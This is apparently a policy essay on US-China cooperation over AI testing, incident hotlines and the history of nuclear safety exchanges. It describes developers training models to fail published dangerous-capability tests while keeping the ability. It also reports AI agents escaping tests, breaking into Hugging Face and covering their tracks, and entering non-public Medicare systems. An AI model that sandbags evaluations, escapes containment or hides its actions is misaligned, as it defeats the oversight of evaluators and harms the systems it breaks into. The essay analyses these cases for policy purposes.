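The exchange on testing that Bessent expected is meant to cover "best practices", according to The Straits Times. If officials share only what is safe to publish, they may mostly repeat what their researchers can already download. They could add more without sharing elicitation methods, either by committing their companies to a common procedure or by setting up a confidential way to report flaws in each other's models.

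It is unclear whether the exchange has begun. The AsiaOne report of Bessent's interview after the Shenzhen summit does not mention model testing.

The usefulness of an exchange could depend on who takes part. Knight and Singer say the Geneva talks failed because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent diplomats who cared more about foreign policy and chips. Trade officials now lead the dialogue on both sides, and few of them can judge whether a test is any good. Knight and Singer suggest including people outside government whom officials listen to, such as members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that includes Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab.

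### Testers and builders need many of the same skills

Critics of sharing can point out that developers now often train a model by giving it tasks and rewarding it when it succeeds. A realistic task with an automatic scoring program is therefore useful for training as well as testing. This makes a complete set of hacking tasks much more valuable to a rival than a testing framework without tasks, such as Inspect.

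The trust threshold can show how much spillover is too much. In the earlier made-up example of a test protocol, publishing paid whatever the other government did (R was 3, T and S were 1, and P was 0). Suppose that publishing also gives away know-how at a cost of c. R is then 3 − c and S is 1 − c, while T and P are still 1 and 0. For c between 1 and 2, publishing pays if

t > (c − 1) / ((c − 1) + (2 − c)) = c − 1.

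If c is less than 1, a government should publish its testing protocol whether or not the other government does. If c is 1.5, it should publish only if the other is more likely than not to publish too. If c is 2 or more, even certainty that the other will publish is not enough to justify publishing. The choice doesn't depend on what a government would learn from the other's protocol, because it can read that protocol whether or not it publishes its own.

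How much a country gives away by sharing a test method depends on what its rival does not already know. American testers gain nothing by hiding a technique that Chinese engineers already know, and little by hiding one they would soon discover. An official who believes that Chinese companies distil American models must also think that they learn a great deal from the models' answers, and a written test procedure would add little to that. But sharing new ways of getting agents to finish long tasks could give a company that is slightly behind months of progress.

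### Training a model to pass

If both countries know the test questions, developers can easily train models on them. Bucknall and colleagues note that a model's scores can be misleadingly high when its training data overlaps with the test. In a test for dangerous abilities, though, a company is tempted to seek a low score, which makes its model look safe. It could train the model to fail the known questions while leaving the underlying ability intact.

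In its tests of laboratory troubleshooting, Shanghai AI Lab calculated a model's safety score from the share of questions the model got wrong, so a developer that knew the questions could raise the score by teaching the model to answer them incorrectly. A developer could also teach a model to refuse every dangerous request in a public collection, but the model might still answer the same requests when they were reworded.

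Each country could guard against this by writing its own secret questions to a shared recipe. If a model failed 90% of the published questions but only 50% of equally difficult secret ones, testers would suspect that its developer had trained it to fail the published ones. When the model is secret too, neither side wants to hand anything over. Bucknall and colleagues point to early trials of secure computing environments that let testers run private questions without revealing them. OpenMined, the non-profit behind that work, has a research agreement with CAISI, according to NIST. The two governments would still have to agree on who runs the computers, which is one reason some people favour a neutral host.

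### Whose results count?

Even a good test achieves little if the other government dismisses the result. American and Chinese estimates of the gap between the two countries' models already differ. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models (Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). DeepSeek put the gap at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The estimates may differ only because they rest on different tests, but each also suits the organisation that made it.

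Chinese officials have several reasons to distrust CAISI. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the chip controls. It tests models for political censorship as well as dangerous abilities, and has described Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as "highly censored in Chinese" (CAISI). After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent gave Beijing another reason by calling America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Americans may in turn suspect that a Chinese state laboratory would hesitate to embarrass a leading Chinese company. A shared test should leave out political content, because the two governments want opposite results on it.

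The two sides also have unequal access to each other's models. American testers can download most leading Chinese models and examine them for as long as they like. Chinese testers have to query American models over the internet, and the leading American companies do not offer their services in China. Shanghai AI Lab still tested five such models in 2025, but American agencies might now mistake a similar project for distillation. Washington could ask its companies to let named Chinese testers submit a fixed number of questions, enough for a safety test but too few to train a competing model.

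The two countries could start small by each testing the same model, an old one with published weights. Each would follow a common procedure, use its own elicitation methods and record its results before seeing the other's. Similar results would give each government some reason to take the other's tests seriously. If one side found much more than the other, both would know that the weaker side had missed something, but the results wouldn't show how the stronger side had found it. Comparing results would reveal a little about each country's skill, but using an old model would limit the damage.

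## What happened when nuclear rivals shared safety technology?

In the early 1960s, the United States told the Soviet Union how it kept its own people from using nuclear weapons without permission. In the 1990s, US weapons laboratories worked with Chinese and Russian laboratories. Supporters of AI safety cooperation with China often cite the first case, while opponents point to how the exchanges with China ended.

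### A lock for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The soldiers who look after the weapon receive the code only after the president has authorised the weapon's use. Early PALs were switches with codes a few digits long. Some later ones disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses.

The United States wanted permissive action links (PALs) because it kept nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe. According to the National Security Archive, officials hoped to prevent "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". In June 1962, President Kennedy used the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) to order PALs for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands.

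A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could also have started a war, so Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had locks too. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described PALs in a public speech in Michigan. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union, and that early PALs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. Knowing that a coded switch interrupts a bomb's arming circuit does not help anyone build a more powerful bomb.

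Both countries stood to gain from the disclosure, and there seems to have been no serious allegation that it leaked anything important. It also required no trust, because the United States asked for nothing in return and locks on Soviet weapons protected Americans whatever else Moscow did. But it is hard to say how much the disclosure achieved. The Soviet Union later put locks on its weapons, but its engineers may well have thought of them without American help.

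The locks also made it easier to deploy more weapons. The National Security Archive notes that Kennedy had stopped sending nuclear weapons to the European allies until there were plans to fit them with PALs. By the early 1970s the United States had about 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe.

### China and Pakistan

China later asked for the same help, and Washington refused. Hecker (2026), who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, recounts the episode in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, drawing on the recollections of an earlier director, Harold Agnew. In 1982 Agnew, by then a private citizen, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. His hosts asked for help with PALs, and he took the request back to Washington. Energy Department officials turned it down, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it.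 Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

The legal argument against sharing permissive action links (PALs) with China looks weak. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to make them, and forbids giving anyone a nuclear weapon. China already had nuclear weapons, and a PAL is a lock for a weapon rather than a weapon itself. American secrecy laws were probably a bigger obstacle. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues thought China might have got help with PALs from Russia instead.

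Pakistan did not get PALs either. Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007) quotes a New York Times report that the Bush administration considered sharing them after the September 2001 attacks and decided it could not. The Times also reported that the Pakistanis suspected American locks might contain a hidden switch to disable Pakistan's weapons. A government can accept the idea of a lock from a rival and still refuse to install one the rival built. A Chinese company would have the same reason to refuse American safety software.

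### The laboratories in the 1990s

Chinese weapons scientists had been seeking contact with Los Alamos since the late 1970s. In June 1990 they showed a group of American visitors Lop Nur and several other weapons sites, knowing that three of the visitors worked in intelligence. Physics Today's *The Chinese Nuclear Tests, 1964–1996* suggests they probably wanted Americans to see what China could do and to be more cautious as a result.

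A formal programme began in 1995. The United States wanted China to join a ban on nuclear tests, stop helping Pakistan's nuclear programme and guard its own nuclear material better. The Chinese laboratories wanted to work with Americans on basic science, and were also interested in making their weapons safer. Hecker's team suspected that in some accidents a Chinese warhead's conventional explosive could set off a nuclear explosion. Hecker recommended including weapon safety, the subject most like a PAL, but the State Department limited the programme to less sensitive subjects, such as guarding nuclear material and monitoring a test ban.

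The US–China laboratory exchange was small and closely watched. At its peak, it paid for the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each of three American laboratories, according to Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), in *The Cox Committee Report*. Each country covered its own costs. A group of officials from several American agencies approved every topic in advance, and counterintelligence staff briefed travellers before each trip and questioned them after it. American delegations brought their own interpreters, and even members who knew Chinese spoke English.

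The Chinese were open about some things but not others. In October 1994, China tested a nuclear device at Lop Nur while Hecker was visiting its main weapons centre, and he did not learn of the test until later.

In mid-1998 the United States and China held a joint demonstration near Beijing of ways to guard and keep track of nuclear material. They also published a guide to the subject in both languages, and that autumn they planned further work on detecting nuclear tests.

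### The Cox Report

Congress had meanwhile begun to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. The committee, led by Representative Christopher Cox, extended its work to the weapons laboratories in October 1998. It concluded in 1999 that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including the W88, which submarines carry. Its main evidence on the W88 was a document that a Chinese informant had given the CIA in 1995. According to the Arms Control Association, China denied stealing any nuclear secrets and pointed to how much information was available in open sources.

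The committee also argued that visits by Chinese scientists made it easier for China to target American scientists. Di Capua (1999), in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*, quotes this passage and objects that the committee ignored the laboratories' precautions. In the longer version of his reply, published by Johnston and colleagues, he says the exchanges never came close to covering anything that could help China's weapons programme.

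Di Capua was responsible for Chinese affairs at one of the laboratories, so he had an interest in defending the exchanges. But the dates support him on the W88, because the informant produced the document in 1995, before the programme's first workshops in 1996. The dates do not rule out a leak through the looser contacts of the 1980s.

Johnston and colleagues criticised the committee for making broad accusations without showing how much China had learned from spying and how much from public sources or its own research. A more balanced assessment by an official panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified weapon information through espionage and that this had probably sped up its work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to improve its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also saw potential value in scientific contacts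 and asked for a separate assessment of them.

China did spy on American weapons, but nobody has shown that the exchange programme leaked anything. Security at the laboratories was still a problem. Presidential advisers called the Energy Department a "dysfunctional bureaucracy", and Congress created a new agency to run the weapons complex, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. Prosecutors held a Los Alamos scientist, Wen Ho Lee, in solitary confinement but never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, though Hecker thinks the plea understated how serious his security violations were.

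China broke off the exchanges. In February 1999 its institutes began to postpone joint work, and a senior diplomat, Sha Zukang, withdrew from a meeting at an American laboratory, saying his presence would inflame passions further. American agencies and members of Congress were also discouraging contact.

Five years later both sides wanted to start again. Qian Shaojun, the general in charge of China's weapons research, asked for an American letter saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who headed the new American agency, could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial", and Qian would not give way. Hecker explains that the Cox Report had humiliated Chinese weapons scientists too, because much of the Chinese public believed the scientists had stolen their best ideas.

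Cooperation continued through China's civilian nuclear institutes. Before the 2008 Olympics, for example, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes unofficial work on nuclear terrorism between 2014 and 2020. NTI (2026) reports that official cooperation on nuclear security has since stopped, but that experts from both countries met in July 2026 at a training centre near Beijing that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier.

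China gained better security for its nuclear material, and the United States gained rare access to the Chinese weapons complex, which it later lost. Hecker believes that China wanted above all to learn how American laboratories recruited scientists and organised research. China later rebuilt its own weapons complex along similar lines, with powerful computers, large experimental facilities and a graduate school. Hecker uses this to argue that theft does not explain China's progress, but a critic of cooperation could find it more worrying than theft, because a country that learns to run a good laboratory can keep producing new designs after a stolen one would have gone out of date. Still, China probably learned far more about running laboratories from American universities and published papers than from a programme with the equivalent of six American scientists.

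### Russia after 1991

Cooperation with Russia went much further. When the Soviet Union collapsed, its weapons laboratories could barely pay their staff, and Americans feared that nuclear material or scientists' expertise would be sold. Laboratory directors from the two countries began visiting each other in 1992. Some of their scientists already knew each other from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which each country measured the other's nuclear explosions. The American government paid for much of the work, including better security at Russian nuclear sites and armoured covers for warheads in transit. An agreement signed in December 1994 let the two countries exchange technical information about the safety and security of warheads, the subject the State Department kept out of the Chinese programme.

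Russia got money and better-guarded weapons, and the United States had less reason to fear that terrorists would obtain one. But in 1999 congressional auditors found that a related scheme, meant to move weapons scientists into civilian jobs, had paid some who were still working on Russian weapons. They also warned that some of its projects could have given Russia information useful for defence. Most of the remaining cooperation ended after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

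This was possible because Russia needed the money, Washington no longer saw it as its main enemy, and the two countries were close to equals in nuclear knowledge. Before the test ban, the United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, compared with about 45 for China, so Hecker expected China to learn more from cooperation than Russia would. In AI, China is now only slightly behind the United States, which makes a one-sided gain less likely than it was in nuclear cooperation with China in the 1990s. But China doesn't need American money, and Washington sees it as its chief rival.

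China's weapons scientists also worked with Russian institutes, beginning in the early 1990s, before the American programme started, and were still doing so in 2020. As far as Hecker can tell, that work has dealt mainly with science relevant to weapons, and much less with security. The United States could not keep China isolated by withholding its own help.

### RAND's argument

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, uses PALs as a model for AI. It argues that the United States may again want to protect itself by making a competitor safer. It says that earlier contact between experts helped the United States share PALs with the Soviet Union, while a lack of contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan. It therefore recommends that Americans get to know Chinese AI experts now, even if they do little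 at first beyond restating what they agree on.

Hecker's account only partly supports this. American and Chinese weapons scientists had been visiting each other for more than a decade by 1994, but officials worried about espionage and China's dealings with Pakistan still kept the programme narrow. Contact between experts seems useful, but it cannot replace political support.

RAND is also wary of sharing safety technology. Giving Chinese developers "seatbelts and brakes" could help them "drive faster and more dangerously", because armies and companies will use AI for riskier work if they trust it more. American officials had a similar worry about Pakistan, which might have kept its nuclear weapons at higher readiness if it had been more confident that it could control them. Kennedy's decision to resume sending nuclear weapons to Europe suggests that the worry was reasonable.

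RAND thinks that even a few months' technical lead could matter. It concludes that the safer choice may be to avoid technical cooperation and instead discuss subjects such as risk management and incident reporting, where Americans could learn from China's practical experience. RAND accepts the reason for sharing PALs but not the method, because explaining a PAL was itself technical cooperation.

### Which AI measures are like a lock?

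A PAL was easy to describe and to separate from the bomb's design, and it did not make the bomb more powerful. The table applies these criteria to seven AI measures. RAND discusses only the last three.

| AI measure | Like a lock? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two people must approve any copying of a model's weights | Mostly | Adds nothing to what the model can do, but is useless once a company publishes the weights |
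| An autonomous weapon needs a commander's code before it can fire | Mostly | An engineer can explain it without describing the rest of the weapon |
| An emergency stop for AI agents | Partly | Simple in principle, but companies will give more work to agents they can stop |
| Filters that block requests for help with pathogens | Partly | They work outside the model, but their exact settings show how to get round them |
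| Tests of hacking ability | No | A developer can use them to train a better hacker |
| Training on people's ratings of a model's answers | No | It makes a model more useful, and can teach it the Communist Party's values as easily as American ones |
| Research into a model's inner workings | No | It has sometimes led to more efficient models, which would help Chinese companies that are short of chips |

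The measures most like a lock control who can use a system, while those least like one change or examine the model itself and so carry the greatest risk of capability spillover. But these riskier measures include some of the main methods for making a model behave well when nobody is there to stop it. Access controls can keep a terrorist from stealing a model, but they do little to stop the model from pursuing the wrong goal when an authorised user runs it.

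Sharing safety technology also depends on who owns the knowledge. In 1962 the American government controlled both the weapons and the locks, so one official could explain the idea in a speech. Companies now hold most of the knowledge about frontier AI models. An American official who wanted to share a safety method might first have to persuade a company to give up a commercial secret, and many Chinese developers would then have to adopt the method.

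On the other hand, AI researchers have never been as isolated from each other as weapons scientists were. China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-author. Knowledge also flows out of China. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's Beijing research laboratory found a way to train much deeper neural networks, and developers everywhere adopted it. Once American researchers publish a safety method, it can reach China without any government's permission.

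A safety device works only if people use it. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, said that the codes meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of Minuteman missiles were all zeros until 1977, though the Air Force denied it. A Chinese company could install an emergency stop and never connect it. Americans would have lost little by explaining how to build one, but they would be wrong to assume that it worked.

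## What can an incident channel do, and why have earlier hotlines gone unanswered?

A hotline helps only if both governments use it. China has left American calls unanswered in several crises, which is a reason to doubt that it will answer on the incident channel agreed in September 2026.

### What the two governments have said

Each government's September text covers the channel in one sentence and does not define an incident. The earlier American proposal, as Stan notes, covered only incidents that count as national security threats, but the agreed text has no such limit. By November, according to EconoTimes, Bessent was describing a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models.

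These versions cover different events. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, imagines China learning that a laboratory in a third country has lost control of a model that is amassing money on the stock markets and trying to break into critical infrastructure. Beijing would have good reason to call Washington about this, but Bessent's November description does not cover such a call.

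Chinese commentators have noticed the gaps too. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary whose title asks what the two countries actually discussed, points out that Bessent leads for the United States but that China has not named an office to answer the line. It adds that the two sides still disagree about who decides whether a threat is serious, and that China does not want Washington to set the threshold alone. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists what the November talks should settle:

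- which incidents a government has to report
- how quickly it has to report them
- what information it has to share
- what happens if it fails to report

Penalties for failing to report would make the channel more demanding than anything in the September text. They could also discourage reporting, because a government that has missed the deadline may decide not to report at all rather than face a penalty for reporting late.

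It is also unclear which line would carry news of a military AI mistake, since the two armed forces plan a separate memorandum on crisis communication. Huxiu retells a CNN report of such a mistake. During the US–Iran conflict, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had already taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless.

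Huxiu suggests that this story led to the incident channel, because the New York talks came two days after CNN published it. That seems doubtful, since the two governments had been planning AI talks for months. A channel would have helped in this case only if Washington had asked about the cargo before sending the aircraft and believed the answer.

So far, neither government seems to have announced that the line is open or said publicly who will staff it, what will trigger an alert, or what should happen after one.

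### Why a warning needs little trust

Suppose an American company's AI agents accidentally break into a Chinese government server. If Washington stays silent and Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to the United States, they may mistake it for an attack, a kind of misreading that Tsinghua CISS warns about. A warning would help China protect its server and would also protect the United States from retaliation for an intrusion it never ordered. Bessent gave much the same reason for the AI dialogue, saying in remarks published by ChinaTechNews that it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

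Made-up numbers can show when a warning is worth giving. Suppose the United States would suffer 100 units of harm if China took the intrusion for an attack, and 5 units from the embarrassment of China knowing about it at all. If China traces the intrusion without a warning, the chance that it sees an attack is 30%. A warning cuts that chance to 5%.

The expected loss from warning China is then 5 + 0.05 × 100 = 10. The expected loss from staying silent is zero if China never traces the intrusion, and 5 + 0.3 × 100 = 35 if it does. Washington should therefore send the warning if it thinks the chance of China tracing the intrusion is more than 10/35, or about 29%.

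This calculation doesn't depend on whether China would send warnings of its own, so a channel like this one requires little trust. Strategic distrust does harm mainly when it leads the recipient, here Beijing, to doubt a warning. If a warning only cut the chance of a misreading to 25%, sending it would carry an expected loss of 30, and Washington should send it only if the chance of discovery were above 86%.

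Judging by the same numbers, a government will probably keep quiet about incidents that the other side is unlikely to discover. A channel that relies on self-interest will carry few reports of them.

### Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet ambassador in Washington sent his messages to Moscow through Western Union. Ruhl recounts that a messenger collected them, and the ambassador could only hope he wouldn't stop on the way. In August 1963, the two governments opened a direct link. They used a teleprinter because a written message gives the reader time to translate it and think. Operators tested the line every hour, and the Americans often sent literature or other nonpolitical texts.

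The link was useful in the Six-Day War of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, which Israel said it had mistaken for an Egyptian vessel. American aircraft took off towards the ship, and Soviet forces in the area might have thought the United States was joining the war. President Johnson used the link to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Kosygin passed the message on to Egypt. Johnson revealed almost nothing by sending it, since the Soviet fleet could probably see the aircraft anyway.

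The link was less useful when the two governments already understood each other. In December 1979 President Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, and the war lasted nine years.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on what to report to each other. Each promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war, and to give notice of some planned missile launches. Ruhl proposes a similar agreement for AI, with advance notice of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. These notices would require more trust than accident reports, because a rival could use them to follow a company's progress. When Ruhl wrote, American companies had to tell their own government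 about large training runs under a Biden order that Trump has since rescinded.

American and Soviet warships used to follow each other at close range, aim their guns at each other and occasionally collide. A May 1972 agreement required captains to keep clear of ships they were watching and banned simulated attacks. Naval attachés exchanged reports of incidents, and officers from the two navies met every year to review them. Serious incidents became less common, although in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

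The 1972 agreement has supporters in both the United States and China. According to Ruhl, an American national commission on AI proposed a version of it for autonomous systems, and Zhou Bo, a Chinese senior colonel, has called confidence-building measures of this kind a model for managing the rivalry. But the American and Soviet navies each wanted protection from the other because they sailed the same oceans and harassed each other in similar ways, and China and the United States have had no such balance at sea.

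### Washington and Beijing

In 1998 the United States and China set up a hotline between their leaders and signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. The agreement created meetings but, unlike the 1972 US–Soviet agreement, gave captains no rules to follow. The Americans wanted to discuss how ships and aircraft should behave when they met, while the Chinese wanted to discuss why American ships and aircraft were spying off China's coast. The two militaries did not agree on rules for such encounters until 2014. In December 2020 the Chinese delegation did not appear for a scheduled video meeting, and each side blamed the other's handling of the agenda. China suspended the consultations again in 2022, but in November 2026 the two militaries met in Shanghai to review compliance with the rules.

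The leaders' hotline faced its first serious test about a year after it opened. On 7 May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said it had used a faulty map. President Clinton tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang didn't take a call until a week later. By then crowds had attacked American diplomatic buildings in several Chinese cities, and many Chinese people were convinced the bombing was deliberate.

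On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American aircraft landed without permission on the Chinese island of Hainan. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until Washington sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the unauthorised landing.

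The two armed forces added a telephone link of their own in 2008. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defence ministry later said the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for talks. But China was not refusing all contact, since Secretary of State Antony Blinken had discussed the balloon by telephone with Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, the day before the shootdown.

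At least one call succeeded. In late 2020, American officials learned that Chinese commanders feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his counterpart and reportedly promised to warn him before any attack. His counterpart had an obvious reason to listen because Milley was calling to calm a Chinese fear, whereas the American calls in 1999, 2001 and 2023 were about US actions that China considered offences.

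Most crisis calls are secret, as Ruhl points out, so the public record probably exaggerates how often they fail. Governments that complain about unanswered calls seldom publicise the answered ones.

### Why has China not answered?

Some Chinese officers and scholars argue that crisis lines encourage risky American behaviour. An American pilot who expects diplomats to smooth over a collision may fly closer to the Chinese coast, as a reckless driver might speed up after putting on a seat belt. RAND has a similar worry about China, that giving Chinese AI developers "seatbelts" could lead them to take more risks. If Beijing thinks uncertainty keeps American aircraft away, it is deliberately leaving calls unanswered, and better equipment will not change that.

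This reasoning fits surveillance flights better than AI accidents, because governments order the flights deliberately. It could still apply to a company's decisions, since an American laboratory might contain its tests a little less carefully if it expected Washington to explain away an AI agent's escape.

Another explanation is that no Chinese official who answers the telephone has the authority to say anything. In a serious crisis the party leadership has to agree on a position first, so silence during the first hours may mean only that it has not yet decided. Officers who guess wrongly can ruin their careers. The defence minister, whom American secretaries of defence usually call, does not command China's forces. In 2001 the leaders may also have been poorly informed about what had happened, because they depended on the account of a military that had just lost a pilot.

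Refusing a call also shows displeasure without using force, and it denies the Americans a chance to present their version first. A Chinese leader who accepted an apology within an hour of the bombing of the Chinese embassy would have struggled to explain that to the crowds outside the American embassy.

American officials face pressure at home as well. When Milley's promise became public in 2021, Trump called it treason. An official deciding whether to reassure Beijing about an AI accident will probably remember that.

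If hotlines go unanswered mainly because decisions are slow, part of the remedy is to ask less of whoever answers. A duty officer could have standing permission to acknowledge a written alert and pass it on, but not to discuss it. The sender would then know that the warning had arrived, although the other side could still deliberately stay silent.

### Talking before a crisis

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body that would do more than pass on alerts. It would have four functions:

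- to develop shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
- to exchange information routinely about risks, incidents and each country's rules
- to set up procedures for notifying each other of incidents
- to consult after an incident and review what happened

A coordinating group led by appointed representatives would oversee several smaller groups, which the two governments would introduce in phases. The smaller groups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Existing defence channels would handle incidents involving military AI in the physical world, such as a drone straying towards a foreign ship.

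Godek and Elmgren model their proposal on the maritime consultations. They argue that the two countries can sustain a dialogue that meets regularly, stays narrow and gives both sides something of practical or strategic value. The consultations' long life supports this, though the interruptions of 2020 and 2022 weaken the case. The proposal seems to improve on the maritime model by starting with definitions. The maritime meetings suffered for years because one side came to discuss safety and the other surveillance. AI talks could have the same problem if the Americans came to discuss accidents and the Chinese came to complain about chips.

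Reviewing an incident afterward may be the most valuable of the four functions. At their yearly meetings, the American and Soviet navies learned which explanations had been honest, and officers who expected to face each other again had a reason to tell the truth. The September agreement provides for an exchange of views and an alert line, but not for reviews after incidents.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, makes a similar case for routine contact in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The piece was written on the day the September summit ended, when the public knew only of an American plan for an incident line. The hourly tests on the Moscow link support its argument, because an operator who has exchanged thousands of harmless messages knows that the equipment works and what a normal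 reply looks like. A Tsinghua scholar whose views appear in the newsletter aisafetychina suggests joint or parallel exercises in which officials work through an imaginary AI incident.

Routine contact also depends on staff who stay in their jobs. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the Geneva channel's failure to survive the change of American president after 2024 mainly to how the two governments had staffed it. Bessent and He Lifeng have kept their channel busy so far, but neither runs an office that responds to computer intrusions at any hour. It would be safer to run the line from a permanent desk in each country's cybersecurity service, with the two men as its political sponsors.

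### If the agents had broken into a Chinese system

Lim and Kok report that in July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Suppose they had broken into a Chinese province's health insurance records instead. This is plausible, because OpenAI has said that a month earlier, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. EconoTimes reports that the company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

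Someone has to notice an incident before anyone can report it. OpenAI might miss the escape if it monitored only the test environment, and the agents at Hugging Face reportedly tried to cover their tracks. The province's engineers would see hundreds of coordinated logins, which look much like the work of a large team of hackers. If they noticed before OpenAI did, any American message would come too late to be a warning and would look like an excuse.

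The engineers would then try to work out who was responsible. They might trace the logins to rented computers in the United States, which would fit an escaped test, an American intelligence operation or a criminal with a stolen account. OpenAI could tell from its records that the agents were its own. American officials would have to take the company's word that nobody had told the agents to attack China, and Chinese officials would have to take Washington's word for the same claim.

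Washington can't warn of an incident it doesn't know about. A company that discovers such an escape has to consider how its customers, its investors and the Chinese authorities will react, and its lawyers may advise it to say nothing until it is certain. A 2025 California law required large developers to report certain serious incidents within 15 days, but to the state rather than to Washington. Lim and Kok note that the plan for an alert system leaves out the private sector. An agreement between governments therefore needs a domestic rule requiring a company that loses control of an agent abroad to tell a named federal office within hours.

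Once officials know about an incident, they have to agree that it is serious enough for an alert. The Treasury might favour a quick warning to protect the trade talks. An intelligence agency might prefer to wait and see how China responds to the intrusion, which would reveal something about China's defences. If the threshold for an alert is vague, each can defend its own position, and the intrusion may be over before they agree.

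A useful first message could be short:

- when the intrusion began and whether it is still going on
- which machines the agents have reached, as far as OpenAI knows
- how Chinese engineers can recognise the agents' traffic and block it
- a statement that nobody ordered the intrusion
- whom to contact, and when the next message will come

Washington's hardest decision would be whether to explain how the agents got in. If they had discovered a new flaw in widely used software, the province would need to know about it to close it. But the same information could let Chinese hackers into any other organisation that runs the software, including American ones. Washington could reduce this danger by telling the software's maintainers at the same time, so that they could release a fix for all users.

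China would then have to reply. The duty officer might have no authority to answer, or might answer with a demand for OpenAI's full records, which would reveal a lot about its agents. Beijing could also publish the message and treat it as a confession. The Americans need at least an acknowledgement and some sign that China will check the explanation before it retaliates.

If each of these five steps had an independent 80% chance of working in time, the whole sequence would have about a 33% chance (0.8⁵). Raising each step to 95% would bring the total to about 77%. Most of that improvement would come from work inside each country, which depends little on the other government's attitude.

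An incident involving a Chinese model could be even more awkward. If someone in a third country downloaded the model's weights and lost control of agents running on it, the developer would have no records of what the agents had done, and Beijing might learn about the incident from the newspapers. China would have nothing to report, even though the incident would involve a Chinese model under Bessent's description.

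### False alerts, secrets and silence

A government could abuse the channel by calling a deliberate attack an accident. If Chinese hackers stole files from an American laboratory, Beijing could report that an AI agent had escaped and ask Washington not to overreact. The excuse would be most suspicious if it came after the victim had complained. An early alert that explained how to block the agent would be more convincing, because an attacker would not want to give that information away. Neither side should treat an alert as a promise of immunity.

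Governments can also use an accident hotline to make accusations. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended one of their nuclear warning channels to cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow not to interfere with the American election. The warning may have been justified, but if a channel carries many such messages, the people answering it will soon be officials whose job is to deny accusations.

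Too many honest alerts would be a problem as well. Huxiu cites a British research group, CLTR, which recorded 306 cases of AI systems getting out of control in July 2026. A channel that carried all of them would produce about ten alerts a day, and its staff would soon stop reading them carefully. Huxiu also cites Stanford's AI Index, which counted 362 AI safety incidents in all of 2025. The totals probably differ partly because the two organisations count different things, as the two governments would without a common definition of an incident.

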